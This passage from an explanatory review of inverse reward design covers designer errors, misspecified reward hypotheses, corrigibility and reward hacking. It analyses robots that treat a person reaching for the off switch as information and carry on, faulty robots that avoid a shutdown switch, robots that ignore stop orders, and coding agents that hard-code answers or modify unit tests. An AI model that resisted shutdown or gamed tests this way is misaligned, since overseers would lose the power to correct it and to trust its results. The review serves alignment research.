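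The other five rewards were wrong even in the easy layouts, most often because of a systematic error. In 25 of the 30 sessions, participants set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good state can be worth more than the best one if the agent can stay in it. Only 30 percent of participants said anything that showed they recognised this. One participant ranked the four states and gave them −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1, with 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which made drinking forever the best policy.

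An IRD agent judges a proxy by the behaviour it produces, so it would take this one as evidence that the participant wants an animal that only drinks. The reward numbers are better evidence of what she wants, because she gave the highest one to the state she thought best. This is the clearest evidence against IRD's central assumption. More proxies from the same person wouldn't help if she made the same mistake each time. Booth and colleagues suggest extending IRD with a model of people's systematic errors.

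Their other main finding is that how well a reward works depends on the learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards, changing only how heavily the algorithm discounted future reward. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. These rankings used the score over the whole of training, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how they behaved in the end.

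In IRD, the agent has to work out what behaviour the designer expected from her proxy reward. If she tuned it to a particular learner, the agent should use that learner in its calculations instead of an ideal planner. IRD allows this, but the agent would need to know which algorithm and settings she used, and might have to train a new learner for every proxy it considers.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

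Published rewards for self-driving cars better show how people design rewards when they have more than an hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them closely. For eight papers, researchers described how they had designed the reward. In every case, they had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. In Booth and colleagues' separate survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

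Trial and error supports IRD's central assumption, because a designer who keeps adjusting her reward until she likes the result usually ends up with one that works where she tested it. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that such tuning would have removed any.

The rewards did much worse when the researchers compared outcomes that the tuning may never have tested. Nine were specified in enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and seven of those scored the crash higher. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would have. One of the nine was for a racing game,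 where real-world safety standards don't apply.

If the car could reach its destination safely in training, safe driving would have been the best behaviour under either a heavy or a light crash penalty. An IRD agent should therefore be unsure which penalty these designers intended, and it need not conclude that they want crashes.

But the agent could still misread a light penalty that the designer chose for a different reason. Knox and colleagues discuss the argument that a heavy penalty can teach a beginner to stop driving. Suppose Alice's proxy gives 5 points for a completed trip and 3 for one that ends in a crash, and her only alternative was to give −5 for the crash. Under the maximum-entropy model, the car would crash on 12 percent of trips with the first proxy and almost never with the second. At $\beta = 1$, a designer who values a crash at −20 would write the first proxy 5 percent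 of the time, and one who values it at 3 would write it 44 percent of the time. If the agent initially considered both values equally likely, it now assigns a probability of only 0.10 to −20. That estimate is badly wrong if Alice strongly minds crashes and softened the penalty to help the car learn.

At least 13 of the 19 papers included hints of this kind, rewarding ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes. Only one of the ten papers the researchers examined closely gave a full account of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. The researchers got the missing details by writing to the authors. An IRD agent would need the same details to work out what a proxy did in training.

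### Writing a reward for someone else

In applied work, the person who writes the reward is often not the person who knows the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 behaviours in the hungry-animal world, said it came from a domain expert, and asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions on the expert's behalf. When the practitioners saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Their success rate was 93 percent when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking agreed with the expert's, and 95 percent when they saw a chart as well.

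These results suggest that $\beta$ depends on the designer's tools as well as on the designer. In IRD's model, someone who picks the better of two proxies 65 percent of the time has a $\beta$ of about 0.6 divided by the difference in the proxies' returns. For someone who picks the better one 93 percent of the time, $\beta$ is about 2.6 divided by that difference. If the pairs were equally hard, the same people had a $\beta$ about four times as high when they could see the score.

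Using the wrong value of $\beta$ can make the agent overconfident. On Alice's map with a dirt route and a grass route, an agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ assigns an 88 percent probability to its conclusion about whether she minds grass. If she picked the right proxy only 65 percent of the time, that conclusion would be wrong in 35 percent of cases instead of the expected 12 percent.

Practitioners also had trouble when they set the weights themselves. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 of them to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Participants watched 15 pairs of recorded flights and saw which flight in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw each flight's new total reward. Six also saw a score for agreement with the expert.

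The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. The agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of test flights when the participant who wrote the reward had seen the score, and in 20 percent when the participant had not. Participants without the score had still changed their weights about 50 times on average. The study had only 11 participants, and the difference in landings was barely statistically significant.

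These rewards failed in the environment people wrote them for, so results this poor would undermine the central assumption if they were typical. But participants couldn't train an agent and watch it fly, as designers normally do, because training would have taken too long for the study. The results are more relevant to designers who write a reward from a mental picture of what the agent will do. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that IRD's training environment could be such a picture, and in that case the evidence that designers are competent is weaker than when they test their rewards.

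### Options the designer never considered

An IRD agent learns from the proxies the designer passed over as well as from the one she wrote, so it matters which ones she considered. Booth and colleagues' participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. In their own experiment, the researchers produced 5,196 rewards by allowing only nine values for each number and removing some rewards that were obviously wrong. An agent that assumes a participant chose from all of these will infer that she rejected thousands she may never have considered.

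Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass, but the template she uses for writing rewards fixes the grass penalty at three times the dirt penalty, so every proxy she can write sends the robot along the dirt route. Her choice of proxy then gives no evidence about whether she minds grass, and the agent's probability that she does should stay at 0.5. If the agent wrongly thinks she could have written a proxy for the grass route, that probability rises to 0.88.

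Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error for many sorts of feedback in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

They tested five versions of the error with simulated people who demonstrated paths on four maps with lava and a goal. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. "The best option" means the best of all the options the person had or the robot thought she had.

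| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | only some of hers | 0.04 |
| yes | all of hers and others | −0.04 |
| yes | some of hers and others | −0.001 |
| no | all of hers and others | 0.23 |
| no | some of hers and others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every version, so the errors often did no harm. The first two averages cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues give a proof that explains why. If the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, swapping her real set with the one the robot assumes turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

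The last version was much worse, with a loss of up to 24.7, because the person's choice can then be the worst of all the options the robot assumes were available. In one example, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava, and she took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have taken shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long path with plenty of lava, when she wanted the opposite.

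Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the worst case less likely, but it wouldn't help with Alice's template, where the agent goes wrong by assuming an option she didn't have. It also didn't help in a test with a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered paths that stopped elsewhere, including one that avoided the lava, and it lost 0.67 points by assuming that the person had rejected that path.

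All of these experiments used demonstrations, and most used randomly chosen sets of options, so they don't show which of the errors are common when people write proxies. In Booth and colleagues' study, an agent that assumed participants had considered every possible reward would include all the rewards they tried and others they didn't. More than half of the participants submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout, so their cases look most like the fourth row of the table, where the harm was modest.

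### How much do errors in the model matter?

No model of people will be exactly right, so IRD would be unreliable if small errors in the model could cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that this can happen when a robot learns from demonstrations. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose reward weights the robot infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observed, so they think such a case is unlikely in practice.

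They also prove a more encouraging result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred weights $\hat w$. $D$ measures how far the person's real behaviour departs from the model, on average over the situations she encounters. The number $c$ is a lower bound on how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the weights change. If $c$ is above zero, halving $D$ halves the upper limit on the expected squared error.

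Their experiments were consistent with this. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated chance or who misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines, and they recorded flights by 10 real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person came closer to their actual behaviour. However, in each experiment the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

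The guarantee doesn't cover the part of the reward that matters most for IRD. If the training map has no lava, changing the lava weight has no effect on the probability of Alice's proxy. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, so $c$ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues say they set this kind of ambiguity aside by assuming that the data identify a single reward. Their result is reassuring about trade-offs tested in training, such as dirt against grass, but nobody appears to have extended it to proxies.

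Large, systematic errors can mislead a robot that treats them as random. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed her errors were random noise. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because she can't see a larger one farther away, and a robot that assumes noise then concludes that the two are worth about the same. By the same reasoning, designers who judge states one at a time may be less of a problem for an agent that expects them to do so.

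### How competent does the designer have to be?

IRD can tolerate many of these failings because it needs designers to be only approximately competent, and only in the training environment. The driving researchers who adjusted their rewards until the car drove well meet this condition, as do most of Booth and colleagues' participants in the easy layouts. The most direct evidence comes from Ratner and colleagues' gridworld study, in which applying IRD to people's proxy rewards reduced regret in new environments. However, the researchers had asked those people to reproduce a given path.

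An error in $\beta$ or in the set of proxies can make the agent wrong about grass. But if Alice chose her proxy only for its behaviour on lava-free maps, the error won't make the agent overconfident about lava unless the agent's prior links the rewards for grass and lava.

This protection depends on the agent knowing the training environment. If the agent wrongly believes that Alice tested her proxy on maps with lava, it will take the missing penalty as a sign that she doesn't mind lava. An accurate record of her tests may therefore improve safety more than a better model of her psychology.

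### Whose intention does the agent recover?

A designer's competence doesn't matter if the designer wants something that other people don't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty reward to an incomplete contract. Economists and lawyers have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, gets an agent to act on her behalf when no contract can cover every situation. A contract to carry boxes across a room may not mention the vase in the way, but a human worker knows to walk round it. Customs, laws and the worker's own sense of what people expect fill the gap. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could use the same social structure to fill gaps in their instructions.

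*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would define the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and there are too many to list.

IRD fills gaps more narrowly, by inferring what the writer could have meant given what she had in mind. It has no separate source of information about customs or other people's interests. Where the training environment provides no evidence, the agent relies on its prior, so such knowledge naturally belongs there. If the prior reflected that people generally dislike having their property damaged, the agent would avoid breaking a vase that Alice forgot about.

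Inverse reward design (IRD) wouldn't necessarily protect something the designer had considered and dismissed. Suppose she works for a delivery company, and her training maps are full of other people's lawns. She wants fast deliveries and doesn't mind if the robot drives over the grass. The IRD agent will correctly infer this, and more proxy rewards from her will make it more certain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define the alignment problem to include what users and other affected people value. By that definition, the agent has learned the wrong goal even though it inferred the designer's intentions correctly.

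For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents among those whose interests should count. They add that the right balance may differ between regions, so one car might need several reward functions. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn. When a practitioner writes a reward for a domain expert, even perfect inference recovers only the practitioner's understanding of what the expert wants.

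The designer may also change what she writes once she knows how the agent will interpret it. If Alice sets a lava weight of −1,000 as a precaution but puts no lava on her maps, IRD disregards the weight, even though she chose it deliberately. If she knows this, she can follow Hadfield-Menell's advice and add a lava cell to a map.

Knowing how the agent works could also make Alice careless. If she trusts it to work out that lawns matter, she may give grass and dirt the same penalty. The agent will take this as a sign that she doesn't mind grass, and drive over it.

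## What happens when the intended reward is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Even with a perfect model of its designer, an agent can only infer a reward that is in its hypothesis space. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among those rewards, so if the intended one is missing, new evidence moves the agent's belief towards whichever wrong reward fits it best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against expecting IRD to perform well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. Their example is a version of Lavaland that encodes each terrain by its red, green and blue values instead of by a label. A linear reward then has one weight for each of these three values, and they think no such reward is likely to represent the intended one well.

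Some arithmetic shows why. In their illustrations, grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so with pure colours every linear reward satisfies

$$\text{value of target} = \text{value of lava} + \text{value of grass}$$

If the target is worth 20 and grass −3, lava has to be worth 23. Suppose dirt is a brown with 0.6 red, 0.4 green and 0.2 blue. Weights of 23, −3 and −68 on red, green and blue give dirt its usual −1. With these weights, everything in training has exactly the value Alice wants, but the robot prefers lava to its target. The worst-case planner can't help much, because every candidate that makes the target good and grass bad gives lava a higher reward than the target. By contrast, the 50 weights in Lavaland's raw-observation condition allowed candidates that penalise lava.

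### How evidence can make the agent certain of a wrong reward

Suppose Alice wants the robot to avoid grass only when the grass is wet, but the robot can't measure wetness. On each of her training maps, the robot can cross either four dirt cells or two grass cells, and three in every five maps are dry. She writes a separate proxy for each map and always gets the route she wants, over grass on the dry maps and over dirt on the wet ones.

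The robot considers two candidate rewards, with equal priors and $\beta = 1$. Either the designer minds dirt and grass equally, with weights (−1, −1), or she minds grass three times as much as dirt, with weights (−1, −3).

| Dry maps | Wet maps | Probability that she doesn't mind grass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.9997 |

After 20 maps, the robot is practically certain that grass is harmless, and it will drive over wet lawns. Cautious planning no longer protects the lawns, because 100 samples from this posterior have only a 3 percent chance of including the candidate that penalises grass.

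Yet the winning candidate fits Alice's choices poorly. A designer with those weights would send the robot over the grass on 88 percent of the maps, but Alice did so on 60 percent. The posterior does not show this poor fit, just as it did not show one when Alice's flight rewards conflicted or when the agent in active IRD wrongly assumed a linear reward.

### What the agent doesn't measure

If the robot has a lava indicator but no training map contained lava, IRD leaves the lava weight uncertain, and a cautious planner can allow for that. A property that the agent doesn't measure is another matter. If two paths $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ differ only in that property, they have the same features, so

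$$w^\top \phi(\xi_1) - w^\top \phi(\xi_2) = 0 \quad \text{for every } w$$

The paths are equally good under every candidate reward, so the agent is not uncertain about how they compare. The designer can't make it uncertain by writing more proxies that use the same features.

Alice's original robot, which labels each cell before valuing it, may be in this position. If it labels a lava cell "target", an IRD agent that receives only the label gives that cell 20 points under every candidate reward that gives the target 20. The agent is then no safer on that cell than a literal agent. Lavaland's classifier condition was easier because the IRD agents used the raw numbers, in which lava still differed from the target.

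### Will the agent accept correction?

An agent that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to let people stop it, because they know something about the reward that it doesn't. The *problem of fully updated deference* is the argument that this reason eventually disappears. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's AI alignment organisation at the University of California, Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour, so people could correct it about the colour but not about the paperclips.

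Suppose Alice's robot is heading for lava that is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and Alice will try to turn the robot off only if the lava is harmful. If she does turn it off, she has to deliver the parcel herself, which is worth less to her than having the robot take a detour.

| Robot's plan | Lava harmless | Lava harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, whatever Alice does | 5 | −5 | 0 |
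| Take the detour at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shut down if she reaches for the switch | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Take the detour if she reaches for the switch | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Of the first three plans, the robot prefers the one that lets Alice turn it off, but it prefers the fourth to all three. In the fourth, it treats her movement as information about the lava, updates its beliefs, and carries on without shutting down. A robot that expects to learn her preferences in some other way has a similar reason to avoid being switched off before it does. If it thinks no observation would settle the question, it can only average over the remaining candidate rewards, which amounts to pursuing a fixed reward.

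The argument holds only if the robot can learn what it needs from people and expects to use that knowledge better than they would. Whether disobedience does harm depends on whether the robot's hypotheses include Alice's real reason. If she objects only to the lava, the fourth plan serves her better than obedience would. But if she has noticed a child lying on the detour, and the robot can't detect children, it will misread her objection and drive on.

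One reply is that people could repair the robot after shutting it down and start it again, instead of managing without it. If that is worth 3 points instead of 1, obeying averages 4 and becomes the best plan. But the robot has to judge the repair by its own candidate rewards, so it will see no benefit if the repair would give it a reward that scores badly under all of them.

The basic IRD agent doesn't fit the first premise, because it reads one proxy, forms a posterior and plans. Learning won't lead it to stop deferring, but it has no reason to defer in the first place, since its calculation doesn't take into account Alice reaching for the off switch. Worst-case planning wouldn't give it a reason either, because in the table, shutting down on request has a worst case of 1 point, compared with 2 points for either plan with a detour. The argument applies in full once an IRD agent also learns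 from answers, corrections or the off switch.

An agent can also misread an order long before it has finished updating its beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal, one observed action may leave the agent unsure which goal is true, however reliable the person is. For example, suppose stopping is the only best action under the true goal and one of two best actions under the rival. If the agent starts out considering the two goals equally likely, an order to stop raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

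### Obedience when the model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that a robot that acts on the mean of its posterior earns at least as much reward, on average, as one that always obeys. The first robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one, so always obeying an imperfect person means losing some reward.

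The proof assumes that the posterior is correct. In particular, a robot that optimises an estimate of the reward can't follow an order unless some reward in its hypothesis space makes that order the best action. Milli and colleagues give an example with two reward features and three actions, which have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). However the reward weights the two features, one of the outer actions does at least as well as the middle one. If the middle action is standing still, the robot will ignore an order to stop.

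They also simulated robots with the wrong number of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, and still earned more than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few. However, the people were simulated, the game was repeated with no step affecting the next, and the robots were responding to orders rather than to a proxy reward. For IRD, the result suggests giving the robot indicators for things nobody has mentioned yet, though it would then have more features to be cautious about.

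*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors in the program itself. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the basic version of the assistance game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky action's value and can advise the robot. There is a 10 percent chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

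In 5 percent of cases, the risky action is disastrous and the robot is faulty, so it takes that action whatever the person advises. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the other cases can add. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot expects 54 points from carrying on. Its uncertainty doesn't help either, since both rewards it considers contain the error.

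Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the program forces the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then shutdown. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one is stopped at 0, for an average of 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, a faulty robot does so, and the loss returns.
- A large reward for shutting down tempts the working robot as well, and nobody earns anything.
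- Paying the robot whatever it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs it slightly more than not avoiding it, and fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain.

How far this applies to IRD depends on where the error is. Suppose the robot's code counts grass cells with the wrong sign. When Alice tests her proxy, the robot will seek out the lawn, and she will probably change the weight until it stops. The wrong sign in her weight then cancels the one in the code. Testing won't expose the same error in a feature that never varied in training. If the prior is built on the assumption that breakages are bad but the code counts them with the wrong sign, most candidate rewards will favour breaking things, and the robot may be confident enough to ignore a protest.

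### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and how they make mistakes, which limits the natural remedy of having the agent learn the two together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$ that turns rewards into behaviour. The agent observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

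| How the person plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| with ordinary human biases | what we would normally say she wants |
| perfectly, one step at a time | to take exactly the actions she takes |
| the same way, whatever she wants | nothing at all |
| by always choosing the worst action | to avoid exactly the actions she takes |

All four rows can predict the same behaviour, even if the agent knows what the person would do in every situation. Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can reduce ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but it doesn't necessarily reduce this kind. Without assumptions about the planner, there is always a reward that fits the behaviour and under which the agent's regret is at least half the largest possible.

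Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The pairs in the last three rows can be specified with little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the first row also gives a pair of about the same length. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, citing evidence that human judgements of rationality are intricate and variable. They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about rewards and rationality that it can't derive from observation.

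A written reward doesn't escape the result, because writing it is also behaviour. IRD's observation model even has the reversed solution built into it:

$$\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right) = \exp\left((-\beta)\,(-w)^\top \tilde\phi\right)$$

Suppose one designer tries to get what she wants, and another wants the opposite but reliably picks bad proxies. Both are equally likely to write any given proxy. IRD excludes the second designer by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. The rule that proxies tend to work well in training is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the choice of proxy alone can't confirm it.

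The fact that the reward is written gives us a reason to accept the assumption. By convention, a reward function is a statement about what is good, so a large positive number on the target is hard to interpret as a wish to avoid it. A designer who tests the reward can also reject behaviour she dislikes. IRD uses little of this information, since it considers only the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. An agent could also treat the numbers as statements, but it would then have to assume that designers mean what they write, which is another normative assumption.

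### Noticing that nothing fits

Adding more hypotheses may not solve the problem of a missing one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that even a complex model may leave something out, and that a robot that keeps expanding its model risks overfitting to the latest evidence. They name IRD among the methods that keep a full distribution over rewards but still assume that the intended one is in it.

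One proposal is for the robot to infer $\beta$ together with the reward. If some candidate reward explains what the person does, the robot will find a high $\beta$ for it. If $\beta$ is low for every candidate, so that the person's behavior looks almost random, the hypothesis space is probably missing something. The method fixes the length of the weight vector because larger weights could otherwise be mistaken for a higher $\beta$.

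They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup and considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot put most of its belief on the right weights and the highest $\beta$. A real person's demonstration of the same task gave the right weights and a moderately high $\beta$. The next simulated demonstration perfectly kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not among the robot's features. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

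In the example of Alice's wet and dry maps, suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for $\beta$ values of 0, 0.2, 1 and 5. After 20 maps, more than 99 percent of its belief is on 0 and 0.2, and the probability that Alice doesn't mind grass is 0.66 instead of 0.9997. But after 200 maps in the same proportions, that probability rises to 0.98. Estimating $\beta$ only delays the false certainty, so the robot has to respond to the low $\beta$ itself.

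Researchers disagree about how a robot should respond when the intended reward may not be among its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask, while one that someone is physically correcting might discard corrections it can't explain. Milli and colleagues recommend obeying instead. Their robot obeys an initial run of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often it would have obeyed if it had relied on its own inference from a single order. If that is well below 100% of the time, it keeps obeying. This improved results when the robot's model was missing features and didn't worsen them otherwise. Obedience seems the better default when the order is to stop, since an order the robot can't explain may be about a hazard it can't detect.

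A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when its hypothesis space is expressive enough to explain almost any single input. With one proxy, standard linear IRD can't detect the problem, because the proxy is itself a candidate and explains its own behaviour. Misfit can appear only when no single candidate explains several proxies, answers or corrections. In Carey's example, a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the check and then does harm indefinitely.

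The agent could also reserve some probability for "none of these", a more direct form of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' retreat to a broader distribution. Suppose Alice's robot gives this hypothesis a prior of 1 percent and assumes that, if it is true, her choices between the two routes will look like coin tosses. After the 20 mixed maps, its probability is 68 percent. The hypothesis doesn't specify what Alice wants, so the robot can't use it to score a route. Someone has to decide in advance what the robot should do when the probability gets high, such as stop or hand over control.

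None of these checks would have worked if all 20 training maps had been dry. Alice would have chosen the grass every time, the candidate reward with no penalty for grass would have fitted well, and the probability of "none of these" would have fallen below one in a million. The robot would then reach its first wet lawn with no sign that the intended reward was missing from its hypotheses. For failures like this, Carey wants a shutdown module small enough to verify. It would work even if the reward, the prior and the list of actions were all wrong, and the agent would have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

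## What is done in larger systems, where the posterior cannot be computed?

An IRD agent may have the wrong hypotheses, but in the experiments so far it could at least approximate a posterior over them, because planning took little compute. To score a candidate for the intended reward, the agent needs a policy for each proxy that Alice might have written. A planner finds a policy almost instantly in a gridworld, but in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act by trial and error, each policy takes a full training run.

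### What the inference would cost

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports training times on a single graphics card. With an existing method, one run took about an hour for a small gridworld, 5 hours for merging traffic, 7 for insulin dosing and 14 for pandemic policy. At those speeds, one run for each of the 10,000 proxies that *Active Inverse Reward Design* used for full IRD would take more than a year in the gridworld and about 16 years in the pandemic task. Even 100 proxies would take three weeks in the traffic task.

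The approximations for small problems still require too much computation in large ones. Sampling proxies reduces the number of training runs, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version needs another run for every new candidate. Borrowing the constant from inverse reinforcement learning requires only one policy, for Alice's proxy. But the agent must then sum over all possible paths under each candidate, which in a large environment is roughly as hard as training an agent on that candidate. Two training runs with the same reward can also produce different policies, so some of the apparent evidence about Alice would be due to chance.

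The number of candidate rewards is a separate obstacle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes only that approximate Bayesian inference over intended rewards is feasible, which is reasonable for a reward with 20 weights. The reward for a language model is often a neural network itself. Even the small one in Liu and colleagues' experiments has 70 million parameters, and there is no obvious prior over them.

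Published attempts to run IRD with deep reinforcement learning or language models are hard to find and may not exist. Ratner and colleagues worked with a gridworld and a robot arm, where planning is manageable. Baur and colleagues approximate a posterior over rewards with neural networks, but they don't infer it from a proxy reward.

Reward hacking also occurs in large systems. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues on language models that write trivial or hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions reports of coding agents that modify the tests, and cites ImpossibleBench, a 2026 benchmark that measures how readily language models exploit test cases.

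This is the two-sensor problem again. As long as programmers write honest solutions and leave the tests alone, passing the tests and writing correct code go together, so a reward for passing is weak evidence of what the developers want when a model does one without the other. An IRD agent could in principle recognise this, but it would need to know which solutions the developers had in mind and how a model trained on each alternative reward would have behaved. Simpler methods do not need this information.

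### Correlation in place of a posterior

Liu and colleagues build on a definition that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024. It starts from a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that is tolerable but leaves room for improvement, such as an imitation of human drivers. The *occupancy* $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ of this policy is the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Take the proxy and the intended reward, and rescale both so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over that occupancy. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the intended reward if

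$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[R_{\text{proxy}}\, R_{\text{true}}\right] = r, \qquad r > 0$$

Reward hacking then means that an agent optimises an r-correlated proxy and earns less intended reward than the reference policy does.

The CoastRunners boat shows how this can happen. In normal racing, a player picks up points while making progress round the course, so points and progress are probably correlated. They aren't correlated in the lagoon, but normal racing doesn't include circling there, so the correlation doesn't limit how misleading the points can be in the lagoon.

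Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), which trains the agent to maximise

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy $\mu_\pi$ is from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if the new policy does something the reference policy never does. The weight $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so the penalty is heavier when the proxy is less trustworthy.

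### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues return to worst-case planning, but with a different set of possible rewards. Instead of sampling from a posterior, they consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. After rescaling, each of these rewards has the form

$$R = r\, R_{\text{proxy}} + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; U$$

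where $U$ can be any reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. Finding the worst reward means finding the worst $U$.

Let $L = \mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the time the new policy spends on each state and action to the time the reference policy spends on it. The worst $U$ gives low values where $L$ is high, after removing the part of $L$ that follows the proxy. Liu and colleagues derive the solution with Lagrange multipliers, and it turns the two-sided problem into a single objective:

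$$\max_\pi\; r\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

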